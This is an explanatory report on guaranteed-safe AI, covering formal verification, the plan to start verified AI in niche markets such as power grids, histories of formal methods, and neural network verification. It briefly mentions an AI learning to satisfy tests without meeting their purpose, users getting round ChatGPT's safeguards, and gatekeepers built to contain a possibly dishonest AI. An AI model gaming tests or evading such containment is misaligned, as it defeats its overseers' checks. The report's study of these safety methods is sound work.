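# Can verified AI mature in niche markets before frontier AI leaves it too far behind?

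## Guaranteed-safe AI and the plan to start in a niche

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to building AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. The guarantee may be a proof that the system stays within stated limits, or a proven upper bound on the chance that it does not. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defined the family in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Most of the tools these approaches use come from formal verification, a much older field of computer science.

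Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems available at a given date, instead train a system, test it, and release it if testing reveals no problem serious enough to stop them. Guaranteeing that a system is safe takes far more work than testing it, so some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want to start in a few markets that already pay for assurance and expand from there. The question here is whether that can work while frontier AI keeps improving.

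### Proof and testing

A short program can compute the absolute value of a whole number x by returning −x if x is negative and x otherwise. A programmer who wants to check that the result is never negative might test it on 5, −5, 0 and a million random numbers, and every test would very probably pass. But the program has a bug. Computers commonly store whole numbers in 32 bits, which gives a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When x is −2,147,483,648, −x is too large to store, and in a language such as Java the result wraps round to the same negative number. Only this one input out of about 4.3 billion gives a wrong answer, so a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it.

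Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked mathematics, that a system meets a stated property in every case its model covers. Here the proof goes by cases. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is positive provided that −x fits into 32 bits. That proviso fails for exactly one value, so the proof does not go through, and a verification tool can report the value responsible. Once the programmer has excluded that input or changed the program to handle it, the same two-case argument covers everything that remains. (For a function this small, a computer could simply run every input. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs, and nobody will ever run those.)

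A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, and verification proves that the system meets it. For a program meant to compute the absolute value of x, "the result is never negative" is a poor specification because a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Adding "and the result equals x or −x" fixes this. Verification doesn't protect against a requirement that someone forgot to include in the specification.

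The proof also relies on a description of the machine, in this case of its 32-bit arithmetic. If the programmer had assumed ordinary arithmetic, where numbers have no size limit, she could have proved the faulty program correct, and it would still have failed on the real computer. A safety guarantee for an AI system that acts in the physical world similarly relies on a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's environment.

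The last piece is the proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take great ingenuity. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. Because the checker rejects false proofs from any source, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, and even an AI system of doubtful honesty can do the searching. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) adds a related advantage for training AI. A system that learns to write code by passing tests may learn only to satisfy the tests, but it is much harder to game a checker that requires a proof for all cases.

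People still have to make sure that everything the checker takes as given is correct. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme's thesis of May 2026, that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, so people need to audit these carefully.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends these ideas from programs to AI systems. Its design has three parts: a world model, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification. The formal definition adds that the specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. It also says the world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification,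 erring on the side of caution where feasible.

The case for this effort starts from the limits of testing. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes the usual evaluation as asking a model a finite set of questions and checking a sample of its answers for safety. An unsafe answer proves that a problem exists, but finding none gives very little confidence that the model is safe, because users will try prompts that the evaluators did not and will build the model into larger programs that nobody tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose developers evaluated it for months before users found ways round its safety measures within a day of release. *Safeguarded AI* calls for a guarantee that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

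A world model is necessary because safety usually depends on outcomes, which cannot be determined from a system's outputs alone. A command to open a circuit breaker may be harmless or disastrous depending on the state of the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would give, from no model at all, through black-box simulators learned from data, to models that human experts have fully audited and models with a proof that they faithfully simplify the laws of physics. They concede that any such model can be wrong and want the guarantee to reflect this. In their simplest example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps but only about 37 per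 cent over a million, which take less than twelve days at one step a second. Even with a flawless proof, a slightly unreliable model can therefore give a weak guarantee over any useful period, unless something else, such as live monitoring of the model's assumptions, compensates for its errors.

Specifications vary just as widely in how hard they are to write. Control engineers routinely write requirements such as that a drone must not collide with anything or that a physical process must stay inside a safe region. Nobody knows how to write a specification for a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

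Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. At level 8, the verifier searches the possible cases and can quantify, after a finite time, how much it has not covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and an ordinary formal proof is the special case where that bound is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires that a human can read and check the proof. A system could therefore count as "guaranteed" while still carrying some risk, for example with a proven failure probability of at most one in ten million a year.

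The design works however the AI system inside it was built, so that system can remain a black box. A gatekeeper lets the system's output take effect only if it has been shown to meet the specification, and a simpler backup controller is ready for when it has not. In the 2024 thesis, frontier models also help to build the safeguard. Adapted versions help experts write the world model and the specification, others search for proofs, and another is trained into a controller whose behaviour is easier to verify. Below, "verified AI" means any AI system whose deployment depends on a guarantee of this kind.

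### The beachhead plan

In business writing, a beachhead is a narrow first market where a technology earns revenue and improves before entering larger ones. The idea is associated with Geoffrey Moore's book *Crossing the Chasm*. *‘Crossing the Chasm’, in Practice*, from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dates the book to 1991 and reports Moore's complaint that people have since given its central idea meanings he never intended.

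Under this plan, developers of verified AI start in markets where failure does serious damage and customers already pay for assurance. They use the revenue and operating experience to build better tools, better world models and a stock of reusable specifications. These let them verify a wider range of systems, and eventually verified AI competes with unverified AI for general work.

This is a reconstruction, and different people support different parts of it. The 2024 thesis set out a plan to recruit entrepreneurs and existing firms to build safeguarded products for specific tasks in specific sectors, in the hope of showing that the method could become universal for many valuable applications. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason why the second step might lead to the third. Thorough testing has to be paid for again with every new AI system, whereas a good specification and a scalable verification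 method, once they exist, should serve later systems at a much lower extra cost. That is a forecast, and the paper offers no cost data for it. Ammann describes the widening in terms of scope, meaning the kinds of system the methods can handle, and scale, meaning how close the verified product comes to real deployment. Others claim much less. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, for example, defends one near-term application and states that it is not arguing that guaranteed-safe AI solves AI safety in general.

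Critical infrastructure is the usual candidate for the first market. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already go through demanding safety certification, so their makers are used to paying for evidence, and Dalrymple and colleagues single out power grids, water supply and dams as systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The sums are large too. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's power grid at £7 billion over 2022/3, so that a saving of one per cent would have been worth £70 million. (ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the British public body that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million over four years.)

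There is also a technical reason to start in a niche, and it may matter more than the money. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications include that scientists already understand the system, that its behaviour does not depend on tiny differences in starting conditions, and that an existing controller provides a baseline for comparison. The difficulty should come mainly from the number of components. A power grid fits this description well. Engineers know the physics and can state much of what "safe" means as limits on voltage and frequency. Operators hold back from installing AI because it is unreliable, and a guarantee would address that problem. Cybersecurity has some of the same advantages, and the programme has since put it first and dropped a planned call for physical applications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

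Such a niche is a long way from general use. Dalrymple and colleagues list eight example applications, from nearly practical to remote. An early one is translating a program from C into Rust with a proof that the old and new versions behave alike. Later ones include household robots, a medical diagnosis system that needs a model of the human body, and a system that designs climate interventions. The translator's world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and likely attacks, but a household robot's has to include people, and it isn't obvious that any amount of revenue from grid operators would help with modeling them.

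### The objection

Suppose that everything so far works, and that developers can build verified AI and sell it to grid operators. The plan may still fail because it is too slow. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Verified approaches that start in niches need decades to mature.
2. Frontier AI changes materially within months.
3. So by the time verified AI matures, the gap between it and frontier AI will be large and growing.
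4. A technology that far behind cannot leave its niche.

Conclusion: the plan fails as a route to general use.

A method is "mature" here when people other than its inventors use it routinely. Maturation time is the number of years from the first convincing result to that point. The competitiveness gap is how much less a buyer gets from verified AI than from the best unverified AI at the same date.

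Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI know this objection well. Dalrymple says it is one reason so little research money goes into quantitative guarantees. He reports that many people think guarantees are impossible, or would "take too long and not provide enough value" compared with using frontier models directly. He also says the programme must overturn the belief that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if provably safe systems existed. By his standard, a system's safety counts for nothing unless people will accept the system in place of less safe alternatives.

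The plan fails only at its last step, which would make verified AI an alternative to frontier AI. A verified grid controller could save money and prevent blackouts for decades even if it never led to anything more general, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that partial successes would be worth having.

Premise 3 does not quite follow from the first two unless we also assume that verified AI matures at its own pace, whatever happens at the frontier. That assumption conflicts with the 2024 thesis, in which frontier models produce the proofs and better models should find them faster. The word "gap" is also a weakness, because an unproven controller's lead on benchmarks is worth nothing to a grid operator if the regulator forbids unproven controllers. Premise 4 is a claim about markets, so the history of other technologies that started in niches while their rivals kept improving can provide evidence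 for or against it.

Premises 1 and 2 have to be tested first because the size of the gap depends on them. Premise 1 needs most of the work. Few people now dispute that frontier AI moves quickly, but it is much less certain how long maturation takes, and the gap grows rapidly with the delay. If some measure of frontier capability doubles every year, a verified system that arrives three years behind faces a rival eight times better on that measure, and one that arrives twenty years behind faces a rival about a million times better. So the inquiry begins with how long formal methods took to mature in the past and how much of that time AI can now remove.

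## How long formal methods took to mature

Premise 1 is that verified approaches that start in niches need decades to mature. Formal verification is one of the formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques for specifying and checking computer systems. Engineers have used some of these methods long enough to test the premise. How long a method took to mature depends heavily on which dates one compares. The three that matter are its first convincing result, its first use in an industrial product, and the start of routine use by people who had not invented it.

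### The estimate of 15 to 20 years

The best-known figure for how long new software ideas take to become common practice comes from a 1985 study by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) and *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) both describe the study. Its varied sample of 17 technologies, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, included Unix, compiler construction, structured programming, formal verification and a US Air Force regulation. Redwine and Riddle used 14 case studies by specialists to date each technology's passage through six phases, from basic research to popularisation.

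Redwine and Riddle concluded that a technology takes 15 to 20 years to be ready to spread to the wider technical community. The mean was 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23. According to Pfleeger, this period begins at "concept formulation", when researchers are still discussing ideas and publishing partial solutions. Maturation time, as defined earlier, begins later, with the first convincing result. Redwine and Riddle also found that a technology, once developed, took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. The figure to compare with premise 1 is therefore probably between 7.5 and 17 years, a good deal less than "decades".

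That average may be too low for formal verification. In 1985 formal verification was still in the fifth phase, in which outsiders try a technology but most of the profession does not yet use it. Of the 14 technologies whose phase Locklear lists, only six had reached popularisation. If the average covers only those six, it leaves out the slow ones. Redwine and Riddle warned that they had too few cases to establish a typical time, and that predicting one technology's timeline from another's would be difficult or even impossible. The histories of individual methods are better evidence.

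### Two industries with a reason to pay

The B method, which dates from the late 1980s, is the clearest case of a formal method that began in a niche. An engineer using B first writes a mathematical description of what each part of a program must do, without specifying how. She then rewrites the description in steps, each closer to executable code. At each step, the software generates proof obligations, small theorems stating that the new version satisfies the previous one. A tool proves most of these automatically, and engineers guide it through the rest (interactive proof). Another tool then translates the final version into an ordinary programming language.

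RATP, the operator of the Paris Metro, backed the method and used it for the automatic pilot of Line 14, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report that the project took over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada, and that nobody has found a bug since the engineers completed the proof. Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, which has done business in B for 25 years, so they have an interest in that claim. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list, reports that engineers proved 8.1 per cent of the project's 27,800 proof obligations interactively, which took 7.1 person-months. That is very little time for software that keeps driverless trains apart, though it leaves out the time they spent writing the models.

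Later projects needed less human proof per line. The Roissy airport shuttle, finished in 2006, has 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,600 proof obligations. According to *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021), only 3 per cent of these, or about 1,400, needed interactive proof. Line 14 had needed about 2,250 interactive proofs for a program just over half as long. A tool also wrote 118,000 of the shuttle's 184,000 lines of B.

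By then, two of the largest suppliers of metro systems routinely used B. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* reports that Siemens has used it for rail automation since 1998 and has installed the resulting systems worldwide, including on a line in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that carries 115,000 passengers a day. Alstom's B-based product now equips more than 100 metros. Lecomte and colleagues say that a team needs one resident expert, usually with a doctorate, plus software engineers who have taken introductory courses and had close support for a few months. People who had not invented B were therefore using it routinely by about 2006, less than twenty years after its introduction and eight years after a system built with it first carried passengers.

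Chip makers had a different reason to pay for formal methods. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions, and Intel could not repair the chips it had already sold. McLellan (2019) recalls management's response as "don't ever let this happen again" in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, a blog post for a company that sells verification tools. By 1996 Intel's engineers were proving properties of the floating-point unit, which handles numbers with fractional parts.

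One technique Intel adopted is symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator feeds particular zeros and ones into a model of the circuit, while a symbolic simulator feeds in variables and computes each output as a formula in those variables. One run then covers every possible input, even for an operation on two 64-bit numbers, as long as the formulas stay small enough for the computer to handle. Engineers can compare the formulas with the specification.

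Intel took 13 years to go from its first proofs to replacing tests with formal verification for part of a processor. For some years it used formal verification alongside testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel then made formal verification the main check on the Core i7's execution cluster, the component that carries out all of the processor's elementary operations. Intel dropped coverage-driven testing for the cluster entirely, so engineers no longer wrote tests to exercise every part of its design.

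### A kernel, a compiler and a helicopter

General-purpose software took longer. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards write in *The HACMS program* (2017) that for decades nobody could verify programs complex enough to be useful. Two projects that published their results in 2009 did much to change this.

One was seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system reduced to the parts that must run with full privileges. Its developers, at the Australian research organisation now named Data61, proved that roughly 10,000 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires. They estimate that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took 11 more. They spent a further nine improving the tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. The kernel was nearly as fast as a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles to send a standard message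 between programs, compared with 206.

The other was CompCert, a compiler for C. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a program already proved correct. Xavier Leroy of INRIA, a French research institute, wrote CompCert together with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source program requires. The code and proof come to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. CompCert's output runs about 12 per cent slower than that of GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's optimisation level 2.

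CompCert has also had an unusually good independent test. In 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers that he found by feeding them randomly generated programs. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified front end and in the description of the hardware, both of which were assumed correct in the proof. About six processor-years of testing found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, which the proof covered, while every other compiler he tested had bugs there.

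DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether components like these could protect a whole vehicle. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, began by giving a red team of professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. The red team found serious vulnerabilities in all of them and took control of a quadcopter in flight. The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. After 16 months the red team had another six weeks, again with the full source code, and could not break in.

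In the next round the researchers deliberately added an unverified camera application running on Linux and used seL4 to separate it from the software that flew the vehicle. Boeing engineers set up a full-size helicopter in a similar way. This time the red team started with administrator rights over the Linux part, and it still could not break out or disturb the flight. In one test the team attacked from there while the quadcopter was in the air. The attack left the camera application useless, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

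This is encouraging for guaranteed-safe AI, which also relies on small verified components to contain a large unverified one. But HACMS excluded attackers with physical access and assumed the hardware was correct. The first rebuilt quadcopter also lacked some functions of the original, including about a fifth of its satellite waypoint navigation. And the red team's failure is only a test result, so attackers with a year instead of six weeks might have done better.

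Neither seL4 nor CompCert was in routine use by 2017, eight years after the 2009 papers. Fisher and colleagues described industry as still adopting seL4. CompCert was on sale but was still being qualified for use in aviation.

Large internet companies, meanwhile, adopted methods that prove less. Developers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, began to use model checking, in which a program searches a design's reachable states for one that breaks a rule. They had found that testing misses subtle design errors that depend on rare coincidences, and in a system that large, a one-in-a-million coincidence happens every second. Model checking a design does not prove that the code follows it. Facebook's engineers prioritized speed with their tool INFER, which checks each code change in under ten minutes. Developers must address whatever it finds before the change goes in, but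 it looks for only two common kinds of programming error.

| Method | First convincing result | First industrial use | Routine use by non-inventors | What engineers verified | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B method | Late 1980s | 1998, Paris Line 14 | By about 2006, in rail | Code for 86,000 lines of Ada | 7.1 person-months of interactive proof |
| Processor verification at Intel | 1980s, on small circuits | 1996 | By 2009 | Core i7 execution cluster | No figure |
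| seL4 | 2009 | By 2017, in helicopter trials | Not by 2017 | 10,000 lines of C | 13 person-years, plus 9 on tools |
| CompCert | 2009 | On sale by 2017 | Not by 2017 | A C compiler, 42,000 lines with its proof | 3 person-years |
| Model checking at Amazon Web Services | 1980s | By 2017 | By 2017, among Amazon's developers | Designs of distributed systems | No figure |

The dates in the 1980s are approximate because many research groups contributed. Most of the later dates are upper limits, since a published account shows only that a practice had begun by then.

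### What spread beyond the first niche

Formal checking of hardware spread well beyond arithmetic units. IBM used it on its POWER7 processor, and *Unleash the Power of Formal for Post Silicon Debugging* describes how engineers at the chip maker NXP use it to track down faults in manufactured chips. The tool either finds a way for the design to reach the faulty state or shows that none exists. According to the paper, beginners can follow its seven-step procedure.

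Even so, these tools prove only particular properties of particular blocks, so they miss problems that nobody thought to check for. McLellan points out that Spectre went unnoticed in modern processors for 20 years. Spectre is a family of security flaws that let attackers infer secret data from the side effects of a processor's predictions about what to compute next.

B has seen little use outside railways. Lecomte and colleagues had expected it to spread further, and they list several attempts to use it elsewhere. The most successful was in smart cards, where the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products, required formal methods from level 5+ upwards. A later version required them only from level 6+, which reduced the need for B. Peugeot used a related notation to describe car systems and improve fault diagnosis, but this involved little proof.

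Full functional proofs, which show that a program does everything its specification requires, also stayed rare. Fisher and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever verify all software to that level. They recommend saving the effort for components that many others depend on, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic code.

Formal methods reached wider markets, but the versions that spread furthest in software proved less about the programs they checked. This weakens the case for the beachhead plan, which requires verified AI to keep its strong guarantees as it moves beyond the niche.

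### Why it took so long

Formal methods had too few experts. According to a 2006 study cited by Fisher and colleagues, fewer than 5,000 people worldwide had expertise in them. The strongest techniques typically required someone with a doctorate. Better methods can reduce the expertise needed. When ClearSy verified the design of a new signalling system for New York's subway, it replaced one enormous model with a collection of models, each a page or two long. Lecomte and colleagues say that ordinary engineers who can reason carefully can now do such work.

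The tools were also weak. Early researchers had to invent their tools before they could prove anything with them. Even after decades of such work by others, the seL4 team spent nine person-years on tools. But progress could be quick. Many verification tools depend on SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In 2011 Daniel Le Berre and colleagues ran ten years of prize-winning solvers on the same computer. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. That is a factor of 25, though Fisher and colleagues call it two orders of magnitude. Faster computers added to this gain.

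The effort of proof has also "historically scaled poorly with system size", according to Ammann. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, a system of ten million lines would take 11,000 person-years to verify, or more than two years' work from every expert in the 2006 count. This estimate assumes that the effort per line stays constant, but interactions between the parts of a system would probably increase it.

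But size was only part of the problem. Fisher and colleagues compare several verified systems, including one with 2,000 lines of code that needed about nine lines of proof per line and another with only 100 lines that needed about a hundred per line. They suggest that seL4 was harder to verify than CompCert partly because it is difficult to specify what a correct kernel does, and partly because a kernel doesn't divide neatly into pieces. A compiler works in separate passes, each of which can have its own proof. Train software is easier still, because it runs one main function in every cycle, mostly on whole numbers and true-or-false values, and its developers write it with the proof in mind. ClearSy has generated more than 300,000 lines of Ada from B without meeting a bottleneck, though Lecomte and colleagues limit their optimism to software that does not run several tasks at once.

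Finally, few customers asked for proof. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only if a standard requires it, a customer requires it, or the method makes a process about ten times faster. Most software companies have none of these reasons. Fisher and colleagues add that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code, so other people bear much of the cost of a bug.

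### Technology or demand

Before the first convincing results, the delay was mostly technical. In 1995, nobody knew how to build a proved-correct operating-system kernel at a tolerable cost. Some buyers already wanted formal methods. Pfleeger reports that the British Ministry of Defence insisted on them for safety-critical systems in the 1990s, when there was little evidence of their benefits and no agreement on what counted as a formal method. Even with a buyer of that size, full proof of a practical kernel was still more than a decade away.

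Demand seems to explain more of how quickly a method became routine once it worked. RATP and Intel both badly wanted fewer errors, and in each industry the method went from first use to routine use in roughly a decade. seL4 and CompCert were working products in 2009 but had no comparable customer, and neither was in routine use eight years later.

I wouldn't rely heavily on that comparison, partly because trains and arithmetic circuits are also much easier to verify than kernels. Their engineers can state precisely what correct behaviour is, and the systems can do only a limited range of things. The niches that paid for proof were also the ones where it was feasible, and five cases are too few to separate the two causes.

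The best evidence that cost and demand interact comes from using B for a simpler task, checking track data. A metro's control software relies on a large set of this data, such as the positions of signals. Engineers used to check it by hand, typically 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, which took more than six months. From 2003 ClearSy wrote the rules in B's mathematical language and had a computer check them, which takes minutes once the rules exist. Several metro manufacturers adopted the method without a standard or customer having to require it, and the French national railway planned to use it on its main lines for ten years. Customers who show no interest in proof at the old price may want it at a tenth of the price, so high cost explains some of what looks like low demand. AI that writes proofs could reduce that part of the delay.

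Premise 1 is therefore too pessimistic about the niche itself. Formal methods took roughly ten to twenty years to become routine there when they had a committed buyer and a tractable problem. The plan ultimately needs them to move into general use, and "decades" looks about right for that move in the case of strong proofs of software. Some methods never made it. Even ten years would put verified AI at a serious disadvantage to frontier AI.

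### The projects that failed

All five cases in the table are methods that survived. Methods that users abandoned have no maturation time, so any average leaves them out. The record therefore makes maturation look faster and more certain than it was.

Lecomte and colleagues openly describe two failures at ClearSy. With the chip maker STMicroelectronics, the company tried to extend B from software to circuit design. The resulting circuits passed their product tests, but the method never caught on. Engineers had to describe the same system at dozens of levels of detail, one model went through 190 iterations, and the work occupied ClearSy's best people. ClearSy also built Composys, a tool for analysing descriptions of whole systems, maintained it until 2012 and eventually gave up the approach. Pfleeger mentions a larger failure outside formal methods. In the years before 1998, many organisations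 bought "CASE tools", programs meant to automate parts of software development, and some of those products were already off the market by then.

Redwine and Riddle's timelines may also overstate how long a new technology would take to mature today, because the technologies they studied spread before most engineers had the internet. Pfleeger observed in 1998 that companies were already adopting promising technologies well before anyone had clear evidence that they worked. Developers were writing in Java while its standard was still changing. A new verification tool could now reach its potential users within days, but its makers would still have to persuade them to write specifications, which most of them have never done.

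## Verifying a network, its output or its surroundings

The engineers in those histories verified programs that people had written. An AI system's behaviour comes from a neural network, which can have billions of parameters that developers set by training rather than by hand. To get a guarantee about such a system, people can try to prove something about the network itself, about each program or plan it produces, or about the equipment around it. Premise 3, that verified AI falls further behind as frontier AI advances, holds for proofs about networks but much less for proofs about outputs or surroundings.

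### The network itself

Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such neurons can compute the absolute value of x if one outputs ReLU(x), the other outputs ReLU(−x), and the network adds the two outputs.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification requires that the output never exceed 1.5. Bound propagation feeds this whole range through the network in place of a single number. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which never happens.

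Branch-and-bound avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Over this range, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, which proves the property in one step. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It computes straight-line bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits on individual neurons only if the bounds are still too loose.

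Neural networks are hard to verify because there can be so many cases to check. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

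Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified networks of that size. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its prototype used 45 networks of 300 neurons each to advise whether to turn. Earlier tools had managed about 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. That took about three and a half hours of computing. A different property took 110 hours for 41 networks, and their tool timed out on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace.

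By 2021 verifiers had handled networks with up to a million neurons, mostly to check that small changes to an image don't change its label, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The latest had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

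| Year | Network | Parameters | Property in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over a range of encounters |
| 2026 | Power-grid networks | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings respect the grid's limits |
| 2026 | Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image |
| 2026 | VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all of the pixels |
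| 2026 | GPT-2, a language model from 2019 | 124 million, one layer at a time | How far a simplified stand-in can differ from the layer |

The high success rate partly reflects the choice of problems. VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition, has been a benchmark since 2022, so the maximum size has not grown in four years. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify. The transformer benchmark uses networks cut down to two or three layers, which correctly label only about 60 per cent of images from a standard set with ten categories. One benchmark does concern language, but its networks have just 128 hidden neurons and classify numerical summaries of sentences. A separate, unverified model produces those summaries, so a proof about the classifier can't show that they are any good.

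OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their frontier models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone can download, had about a trillion parameters in 2025. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

Researchers have made some progress on verifying language models by analysing them in parts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to understand it. They prove bounds on how far the substitute can differ from the original when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. They work one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Over successive layers, the bounds widen until they are too loose to be informative. At one layer of GPT-2, the proof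 covered a range of inputs about five times too small to connect with the layer before it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also addresses the problem of carrying guarantees through many layers, again for models no bigger than GPT-2.

A better verifier would not necessarily help, because the network may not have the property being checked. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but that lowers their performance. In the 2026 competition, one such network labelled 57 per cent of images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 35 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of the same images correctly, but without any proof of robustness.

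Verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool that came fourth. A proof checker would catch false claims of safety, but the organisers describe requiring proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal.

So if developers have to verify the network itself, a more capable frontier model widens the gap, at least as long as more capable models are also larger. Frontier AI does help to build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make a tool called vibecheck in two months, and it came second, solving 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164. But even the field's best tools still fall short by a factor of thousands. They are also limited by memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the peak requirement by splitting the work between two graphics processors,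 but this made the bounds far looser on deeper networks. A second method kept the bounds identical but reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39 per cent.

Verified networks could still be used in the niche. A grid operator may need only a small network for a well-defined job. The competition's grid benchmark uses networks that predict how to meet demand within limits on voltage, generation and the load on each line. These networks are small enough for current tools to try to verify, and frontier AI could help train them.

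### The output

Leading supporters of guaranteed-safe AI do not propose to verify the internals of frontier models. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees with critics that proving properties of large transformers is unlikely to be practical, and says this is why he and his co-authors concentrate on gatekeepers. Ammann likewise says the approach is meant to contain an advanced system while people still get useful work out of it, not to shape the system's goals or thoughts.

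One way to verify an AI system's output is to require a proof with every output. The user gives the system a specification, for example that a program must sort any list without losing an entry. The system returns a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The program can run only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

Finding a proof can be hard because there are so many ways to go wrong. If a proof has 50 steps and 20 moves look plausible at each one, there are 20⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁵. A good mathematician or AI system searches only a tiny fraction of them, but the search may still take years or fail. The checker only has to confirm that each of the 50 steps in the finished proof follows a permitted rule. However long the search took, the checker's work depends mainly on the length of the proof and how much calculation each step involves.

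The work of checking a proof does not depend on the size of the model that wrote it, because the checker uses only the specification, the program and the proof, not the model's parameters. The same 50-step proof takes as much work to check whether a trillion-parameter model or a student submits it.

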